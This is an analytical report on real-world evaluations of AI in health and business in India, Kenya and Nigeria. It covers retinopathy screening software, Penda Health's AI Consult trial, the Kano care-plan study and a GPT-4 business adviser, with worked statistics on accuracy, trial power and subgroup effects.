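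Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, found a similar spread in northern India when they tested products before choosing one. They invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had US approval, dropped out when an interim analysis showed low specificity. In 2021 they ran the remaining three products on photographs of 500 eyes, taken at a hospital clinic in Chandigarh and a village health centre nearby.

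The human grader who supplied the reference found retinopathy in 27.5% of the eyes. One product flagged 89.2%. It detected about 98% of the diseased eyes (its sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 14% of the healthy ones (its specificity), so a clinic that used it would have referred nearly everybody. The researchers chose a product that flagged 21.2%. Its specificity was 96%, but its sensitivity was 68%, so it missed nearly a third of the diseased eyes.

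The company spent four months retraining its software, and in February 2022 the team installed it at a community health centre in Moga, a farming district of Punjab. Light and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows of a room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen without drops. These steps and other changes, such as sturdier equipment, raised the share of gradable images to 95.6%. In Heeks's terms, the team narrowed the design-reality gap by changing the clinic to suit the software.

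This product accepted too many images, the opposite fault to Google's. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes in Moga ungradable, and 21 of those had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that hides the retina. The software rejected only four eyes, none of which had a cataract. Some patients will therefore have received a grade for a retina that nobody could see properly, so the software's gradability rate of 99.5%, compared with ARDA's 79%, doesn't show that it performed better. A patient with a cataract also needs an eye doctor whether or not they have retinopathy.

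The published sensitivity and specificity for Moga appear to be swapped and need correcting before anyone uses them. The paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for detecting retinopathy. It also reports that the software flagged 124 eyes, while 189 had disease according to the reference. At a sensitivity of 99.6%, the software would have correctly flagged 188 eyes, more than it flagged in total. If the two figures are swapped, it correctly flagged 64.7% of the 189, or about 122, and wrongly flagged about two, which matches the reported total of 124. The paper's positive and negative predictive values also fit once they are swapped with each other.

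The paper's discussion repeats the original figures and suggests that retraining raised the sensitivity from 68% to 99.6%. On the corrected figures, the sensitivity after retraining was about 65%, no better than before. The product's sensitivity was higher for moderate or worse disease, at 78.9%, but it detected only about a quarter of the eyes with macular edema.

### After the referral

A month after screening, the Moga team telephoned the 64 people it had referred, a follow-up that few accuracy studies do. It reached 28, and 9 of them said they had gone for an eye examination. The team counted all nine as having visited an ophthalmologist but noted that five went to places with no eye care services, so as few as four may have seen an eye doctor. One had laser treatment, and a doctor advised another to have injections.

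Eleven of the other 19 said they did not go because it was harvest season. The rest mentioned a lack of time or family support, dependence on relatives for money, being away from home, or other illnesses.

The nine people who had gone were 14% of the 64, or 32% of the 28 reached by telephone. Nobody knows what the other 36 did, and some people may have gone after the harvest, too late to be counted. Even among those reached, about two-thirds had not gone within a month, however accurate their result was.

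Screening that gives an instant result can help reach patients who would be referred for an eye examination but never have one. Retinal Physician's review cites a randomized trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered an AI eye examination during an ordinary clinic visit completed one, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. The difference was largely because the AI examination took place on the spot. The review also cites evidence that AI screening increases attendance at follow-up appointments, so the low figure from Moga may not be typical.

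Screening can help prevent blindness when treatment is available, as England's experience shows. Its national program began in 2003 with human graders and now screens over two million people a year. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Public health specialists have long advised that treatment facilities should be in place before screening begins.

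### The chain of conditions for eye screening

The formula H = A × U × C × F × W shows how these losses combine. The calculation is only illustrative, because its figures come from different countries and the last one (W) is a guess. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with severe retinopathy, half are screened in a given year (A), roughly the most that Thailand had managed. The software accepts 80% of their photographs (U) and recognises 97% of the disease in those (C). Of the people it refers, 32% see an eye doctor (F), as in the more favourable reading of the Moga results. Treatment then works for 90% of them (W).

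The product is about 11%, or 112 people. That is slightly too low, because the programs in both countries also referred patients whose photographs were rejected. Of the 500 people screened, 388 get a referral for disease and 100 for a bad photograph. If 32% of these 488 attend and treatment works for 90% of those who attend, 141 people benefit.

With a perfect classifier, 144 people would benefit instead of 141. Doubling attendance would raise the number to 281, as would screening everyone with diabetes instead of half. If attendance were only 14%, the lower figure from Moga, about 61 people would benefit.

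The formula leaves out people without severe disease, who compete for the same appointments. At the Tamil Nadu prevalence of 3.7%, the 1,000 people with severe disease would be among about 27,000 with diabetes. Half of these would come for screening, including about 13,000 without severe disease. If the software rejected a fifth of those 13,000 people's photographs and the clinic referred everyone affected, 2,600 people would need an appointment. Assuming the same 32% attendance rate, they would fill over 800 appointments, compared with 156 for the people with severe disease. Some of those visits would be worthwhile, since cataracts are a common cause of bad photographs. Many of the others could be avoided if a specialist reviewed the rejected photographs first, as in Beede's Thai clinics.

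## Language-model advice for clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Advice about a feverish child is harder to score than a retinopathy grade, which specialists can check by looking at the same photograph again. The value of the advice depends on what the clinician asked, what she prescribed and how the child did afterwards. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as advisers to primary care staff. The advice did much better on some measures than on others.

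The Kenyan studies took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

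### How AI Consult reads a clinician's notes

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is part of the clinics' electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The clinical officer types the patient's complaint, the examination notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines into separate fields. Each time the officer leaves a field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

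A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still reject the advice. Njeri gives the example of a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert appeared with advice to check his heart, because his recorded heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

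Penda reached this design by trial and error. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a first version, from February 2024, in which clinicians had to press a button and choose a prompt. Staff used it in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to take them back. Early red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold before staff learned to ignore the alerts. In Heeks's terms, these changes narrowed the design-reality gap.

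Reviewers disagreed about the safety of the first version. Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a random sample of 100 cases would be about 3 in 10,000. The two groups must have applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of cases.

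### Fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. Nearly all of these researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

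These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors, the rates were about 57% and 49%, which means one fewer visit with an error for every 14 patients. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be almost 29,000 fewer such visits.

Eight days after the visit, 4.3% of patients in the group without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the question. Still, if reviewers saw a treatment error in about half of all visits and only about 4% of patients were still unwell, most of those errors cannot have delayed recovery much. Some may have done harm that a phone call after eight days would miss, such as an unnecessary antibiotic that adds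 to drug resistance.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere afterward was an even worse guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were judging the visit by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

The size of the reduction in errors is uncertain. Two physicians reading the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, averaging about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for those without it. A longer note leaves a reviewer fewer gaps to mark down, even if the patient received the same care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most.

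Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the records. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. The researchers suggest that the larger figure may reflect Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had been revising their notes to pass one OpenAI model's checks, and another OpenAI model graded those notes.

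The results also depended on a good deal of management effort. In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some training but little coaching, and treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Managers then began tracking each clinician's rate, telling clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and arranging peer coaching. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

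News outlets reported the 16% and 13% figures. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, later warned against celebrating too early (Okumu 2026, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*).

### The randomized trial

A separate trial of AI Consult began in Penda's clinics four days after the rollout study ended. The rollout study had already assigned clinicians at random, so the new trial's main advance was to make the patient's health the primary outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues described the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026.

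The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event.

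Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, this ratio means about 23% fewer failures with the tool after adjustment. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not find a statistically significant difference.

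News coverage of this result could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the 2.2% and 2.0% figures, which suggest that the tool made things very slightly worse. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both describe the same 196 failures and say that the difference was not statistically significant.

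### Why the raw and adjusted figures point opposite ways

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08. The reversal is probably due to differences in how the two groups were spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the others. If Zimmerman's patients tend to be sicker, the AI Consult group will tend to have more failures even if the tool has no effect. The adjusted analysis allows for a different underlying failure rate at each clinic, so it relies mostly on comparisons between patients at the same clinic.

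An imaginary trial at two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 55 of 4,000 (1.4%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic. The combined figures make it look harmful because half of the patients with the tool went to Clinic A, compared with one in eight of those without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

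The analysis also adjusts for the individual clinician. In the raw totals, a clinical officer who saw 300 patients counts ten times as much as one who saw 30. The adjusted model gives the busier officer less than ten times the weight, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could therefore have pushed up the raw figure for the AI Consult group.

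The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues report patient numbers for each clinic but not failure rates, so the explanation based on differences between clinics is probable but unproven. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other. These 90 patients are a small share of the 9,000, but their outcomes could affect the result because there were only 196 failures.

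### Better notes and unchanged prescribing

The family physicians also read the notes from 2,000 visits. They rated the AI Consult group higher on the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher on each. On physician ratings, the trial's results were consistent with the earlier study's.

Prescribing records, however, showed that 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38°C received antibiotics in the AI Consult group, compared with 79% in the other group. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The AI Consult group spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, possibly because clinicians chose cheaper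 ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

A panel's review of 1,000 red alerts helps explain why good advice had so little effect. The panel judged 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

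In the chain of conditions, C (a correct output) was about 92% for these alerts, and F (somebody acts on it) was 19.5%, counting only full compliance. If clinicians followed good and bad advice equally often, about 18% of the alerts were both sound and fully followed. Flawless advice would have raised this to 19.5%. Partial compliance will have helped somewhat, so the real loss was smaller, but most of it still occurred after the model had answered.

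The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians, since it judged them from the record. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. If a clinician had not written down the vomiting, it would have seemed to the panel that they were ignoring good advice for no reason.

### Paired care plans in Kano

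*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked the advice against the judgments of physicians who had examined the same patients. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care, but in understaffed public clinics they are often the only people a patient sees.

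Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version. The patient then saw a physician, who made a fresh assessment and provided the actual treatment. Research staff offered further tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Finally, the physician rated the health worker's two plans, which were labelled only A and B.

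Both plans came from the same health worker and concerned the same patient, so an uneven mix of clinics could not distort the comparison as it did at Penda. But nobody received treatment under either plan, so the study could not measure recovery.

The study included 660 patients between January and May 2025. At first, a software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan before the revised one. Abaluck and colleagues therefore limited their analysis of the physicians' ratings to the 491 patients who came after they had fixed the error. About 450 of those patients have ratings.

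After reading the model's advice, health workers changed the tests for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them give better care. They reported an error in only 0.5%, perhaps because reporting one meant extra paperwork. But when they left the study, more than half said the advice sometimes contained errors.

Abaluck and colleagues then judged the plans by the opinion of the physician who had seen the patient, similarity to that physician's own plan, laboratory results, and the opinion of academic physicians who read the notes.

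| What the evaluators counted | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to academic reviewers (59 patients) | 63% | 48% |
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |
| Plans with an error, according to on-site physicians (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |
| Plans lacking a drug the physician prescribed (660 patients) | 66% | 64% |
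| Wrong treatment decisions for the three tested conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the academic reviewers saw a clear improvement. They read the notes of 59 atypical patients, whom the researchers had picked because the on-site physician saw serious harm or a large difference between the plans. The choice of cases does not explain the disagreement, because the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients showed no significant improvement.

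Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The advice led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic reviewers gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The academic reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment, or thought it irrelevant to the complaint that brought them in. The study can't show who was right, and neither could a trial with a 14-day follow-up like Penda's, because high blood pressure does most of its damage over years.

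The on-site physicians found some small improvements in the full group of 450. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked necessary care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. There was weak evidence that the advice prevented a few of the most harmful errors.

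The laboratory results were mixed. Before the advice, health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, although it was the dry season and only 2.6% had it. The advice led to 30 fewer malaria tests, which was mostly a saving, since only one of them would have been positive. In that case, the model had said to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug.

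For the other two conditions, the advice led to more tests, but these found few cases. An extra 15 urine tests found one infection, and an extra 27 blood tests found one case of anaemia. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so finding one infection in 15 tests may be worth the money. The study's own testing found 49 patients with anaemia. Health workers had ordered a test for four of them before the advice and five after it. The physicians had also ordered a test for only four, so an evaluator who used their decisions as the reference standard would have counted it as correct not to test the other 45.

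Health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out useful advice. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which about 53% would have brought the treatment plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected from choosing at random. These percentages are approximate because another language model, GPT-5, classified the suggestions. The health workers filtered out very little bad advice, although developers often present a human's ability to reject it as a safeguard. A lay person using a chatbot has even less training to judge its advice.

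### What a written record cannot show

A reviewer who reads a patient's record can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, but can't see symptoms the clinician never asked about. For example, a woman with a fever and a cough might also have pain when urinating. If nobody asks about the pain, the note will describe a chest infection and suitable treatment for it, and the reviewer will have no reason to object. A language model that reads the same note has no more information than the reviewer.

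Evaluating a tool from patient records alone can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 patients have a urinary infection and none gets the right treatment. The clinician asks 10 of them about pain and records it, but doesn't recognize the infection. She never asks the other 10. A tool that reads her notes prompts her to treat 5 of the first 10. A reviewer with only the records sees errors fall by half, from 10 to 5, while a physician who examines all 20 patients sees them fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15.

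*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 short written case descriptions. The writers of the descriptions had already chosen which facts to include, so the test leaves out the work of getting that information from the patient.

Software can prompt clinicians for some missing information. Penda included examples in GPT-4o's instructions so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. Njeri's yellow alert worked because somebody had recorded the baby's heart rate. Prompting clinicians to ask a question that is relevant to only one patient in fifty is much harder, because an alert for every such question would soon overwhelm them.

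Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered. They replaced the symptoms and examination findings in the health workers' plans with the physicians' versions and asked the model for advice again. Its suggestions for laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physicians' choices, but its drug suggestions did not improve significantly. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes were also incomplete.

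Direct examination is also an imperfect standard. The physicians in Kano compared each plan with their own, so a different but equally good treatment could count as an error. They correctly guessed which plan had used the model's advice 58% of the time and tended to prefer the plan they thought had used it, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. They also judged the first plan they read more harshly, so the random order mattered.

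### How many patients a rare outcome needs

Researchers could avoid all these arguments about judgement by counting patients who fail to recover, but at Penda only about 2 in 100 did. The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

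For a fall of a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, the top of the fraction is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344 and the bottom is 0.005², or 0.000025. Detecting a fall of this size takes about 11,000 patients per arm. The last column of the table shows each answer multiplied by 1.5, the allowance Agweyu and colleagues made for clustering. Clustering is the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results.

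| Fall in failures | Failure rate with the tool | Patients per arm | Patients per arm, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| A quarter | 1.5% | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The Penda trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. If AI Consult actually reduces failures by a quarter, close to the trial's own estimate, a trial of that size had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result.

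Penda enrolled its patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, it would need nine or ten months to enrol enough patients to detect a fall of a quarter, and more than five years to detect a fall of a tenth, by which time the model would be long out of date. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending the trial to look for a change in hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it because of the number of patients needed.

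A trial that enrolled only sicker patients could be much smaller. If treatment would fail for 10% of them without the tool, about 2,000 patients per arm would be enough to detect a fall to 7.5%, before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to sicker patients.

### The case for the tool

The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult to one more. This makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore have little effect on how many recover.

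The trial also found no safety signal. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. With so few events, the confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues caution against treating the result as proof that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

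Cost is a stronger argument for the tool. GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, or about $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. If the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, Penda would pay $8 in model fees for each failure prevented. If failures fell by only a tenth, it would pay about $20 for each one prevented. These figures hold only if the tool does prevent failures, and they leave out the electronic record, the staff who maintain the tool and the coaching that the first study depended on.

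Newer models have surpassed GPT-4o, and Penda built AI Consult so that it could switch models. Better advice would probably help more in Kano than with Penda's red alerts. In Kano, nearly half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the physician's, while 92% of the advice in Penda's red alerts was already sound. To help at Penda, a better model would have to detect problems that GPT-4o missed, or explain its advice well enough that more clinicians followed it.

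Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that the tool might do more good in weaker clinics, because Penda already audits its care and gives its clinicians regular feedback. Toyama's amplification thesis implies the opposite, since a weaker clinic has less capacity for the tool to amplify. The Kano results fit Toyama's view somewhat better. The on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the health workers' original plans, so there was much to improve, but the advice removed very few of the errors. However, the two projects used different instructions and staff, and nobody has yet tested AI Consult in a poorly staffed public clinic and compared the results with Penda's.

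## A chat adviser for small businesses in Kenya

The Penda trial did not show whether AI advice does more for strong performers or for weak ones. Another Kenyan experiment, run two years earlier, had compared the two among small businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 640 business owners a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, then surveyed everyone about sales and profits. The average effect was close to zero, but the weaker businesses did worse with the adviser and the stronger ones probably did better.

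Benchmarks could not have predicted this because they don't include business owners, who have to work out what to ask and then decide which suggestion to try with their own money.

### Who took part and what they received

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Applicants had to run a business and complete three surveys between May and August 2023, which excluded people likely to drop out later. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run a business for about a year. Food, clothing and farming were the most common trades, and profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings a month (roughly $130). Because so many participants were graduates, the owner of a "weaker" business did not necessarily have little schooling.

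The team spent about four months developing the adviser. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, and to avoid expensive or high-tech ideas. An owner who needed capital would get advice about raising it from relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of from venture capitalists. Users could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. The researchers warned users that some advice might be wrong and showed them how to describe their business in detail.

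The control group received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization, with regular reminders to use them. The researchers expected the guides to have little effect, and only one of the 640 participants mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. An offer of help may itself make owners think harder about their business, or report better figures to please the researchers, so the guides served as a placebo meant to produce the same reaction in the control group. Owners who chatted with an adviser may still have felt more grateful than those who were sent guides they didn't use. But gratitude would raise reported profits, so it cannot explain the fall among weaker businesses.

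In each survey, owners reported their total sales and their profits after expenses and wages for the past 7 days and the past 30 days. Owners whose businesses had all closed entered zero. Otis and colleagues put the four figures on a common scale, combined them into one index, and capped extreme values so that a few very large businesses would not dominate the result. The owners reported these figures from memory, but the researchers reduced the noise by pooling four follow-up surveys over two months and adjusting for earlier performance. About 97% of participants completed all four surveys.

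### Opposite effects in the two halves

Before the adviser became available, the researchers had divided the businesses at the median of earlier performance. The 2024 draft gives these effects:

| Group | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to 0.38 |
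| Difference between the halves | 0.27 SD | 0.06 to 0.48 |

In the draft, these effects correspond to a loss of about 8% in sales or profits for the weaker half of businesses and a gain of about 15% for the stronger half. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a difference of over 0.20 SD between the two halves.

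The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The interval for the stronger businesses includes zero, and the final version says only that they "may have benefited". But the researchers' 2026 article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, presents the gain as a fact.

Researchers who split a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that, by chance, seems to gain or lose. Otis and colleagues limited this risk by registering in advance that they would split the sample by earlier performance, gender, and frequent use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a clear difference, and that difference remained after they corrected for testing all three splits. The finding on ChatGPT use is harder to interpret because reports of participants' earlier use of AI conflict. According to the article, 80% had never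 used a generative AI tool, but according to the study's appendix, 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week.

Toyama's amplification thesis predicts that stronger owners will gain more, but not obviously that weaker ones will lose, since a useful tool should still help an owner with little capacity a little. The thesis fits the weaker owners' losses only if the adviser also amplified poor judgement.

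### When a gain and a loss cancel out

Suppose the weaker half of the businesses using an adviser normally make a monthly profit of 10,000 shillings and the stronger half make 40,000. With the adviser, each weaker business makes 1,000 less and each stronger one makes 1,000 more. Average profit stays at 25,000, so a trial that reported only the average would show no effect, even though the weaker businesses lost 10% of their profits and the stronger ones gained 2.5%.

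The result also depends on the unit. Averaging the percentage changes would give a fall of 3.75%, not zero. Otis and colleagues registered versions of their index in shillings and on a scale closer to percentages, and got their weakest results on the second. They prioritized shillings, arguing that the other scale is too sensitive to businesses that report zero.

Detecting a difference between groups usually takes many more people than detecting an average effect. If half of the users get the tool, and s is the standard deviation of profits, the total number needed to detect an average effect of size d is roughly:

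N = 31.4 × (s / d)²

To detect a difference of size D between the effects in two equal halves, it is:

N = 125.6 × (s / D)²

Both formulas use the same conventions as the Penda calculation. The multiplier for the difference is four times as large because each half contains only half of the users, which makes its estimate noisier, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds more noise. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10,000 shillings in both halves.

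| What the trial should detect | Users needed in total |
|---|---|
| An average gain of 1,000 shillings | 3,100 |
| A gain of 1,000 in the stronger half, tested on its own | 6,300 |
| A gain of 1,000 in one half and none in the other, tested as a difference | 12,600 |
| A gain of 1,000 in one half and a loss of 1,000 in the other, tested as a difference | 3,100 |

A difference between two groups is easiest to detect when a tool has opposite effects on them, because the gap between equal and opposite effects is twice as large as either one. An evaluator is much more likely to miss the difference when a tool helps stronger users and does nothing for weaker ones.

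The Kenyan trial estimated the difference between the halves less precisely than the average effect, with intervals 0.42 SD and 0.22 SD wide. Judging from those widths, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.16 SD or a difference of about 0.30 SD. Estimates that only just pass a significance test tend to be too large, so a repeat of the trial might well find a smaller difference.

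### Questions asked and advice followed

Weaker and stronger owners used the adviser in much the same way. About 90% of the weaker owners and 86% of the stronger ones asked at least one question, and the median user sent eight or nine messages. Around a fifth of the questions in each group were about new business ideas, and many others were about farming, money or finding customers. One coffee vendor asked for a polite way to refuse credit to people who didn't pay.

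Otis and colleagues also trained software to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was in the weaker or the stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Predictions from the adviser's answers were no more accurate. The test could have missed a modest difference between the two groups. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker owners did worse with the adviser because they asked about harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation.

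In the follow-up surveys, owners described recent changes to their business in their own words. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the adviser. Stronger owners with the adviser showed no such increase, but they were more likely to credit the adviser. They also used more words that few other owners used, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made changes specific to their own business. One internet café owner, for example, started renting out gaming accessories.

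Discounts can easily reduce profits. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount cuts the profit on each sale from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn as much.

A conversation with a milk seller in the weaker half shows how such advice could do harm. The seller had raised prices after a supplier did, and had lost customers. The adviser's suggestions included bulk discounts and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, which would have cut the seller's margin further. The seller later tried other dairy products and had trouble finding a reliable supplier. After the seller reported that yoghurt had not worked, the adviser gave another list of suggestions, starting with making cheese.

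One owner in the stronger half, who ran a fast-food stall near a minibus station, argued with the adviser. The owner pointed out that low-income customers couldn't afford unusual dishes and that passengers passing through were a poor source of feedback. The researchers chose these two conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either pattern was.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes similar filtering. Many interviewees treated the AI's output as a first draft. One, who hosts a radio segment for entrepreneurs, asks ChatGPT for topics and then looks for real cases from the Hausa-speaking community to illustrate them.

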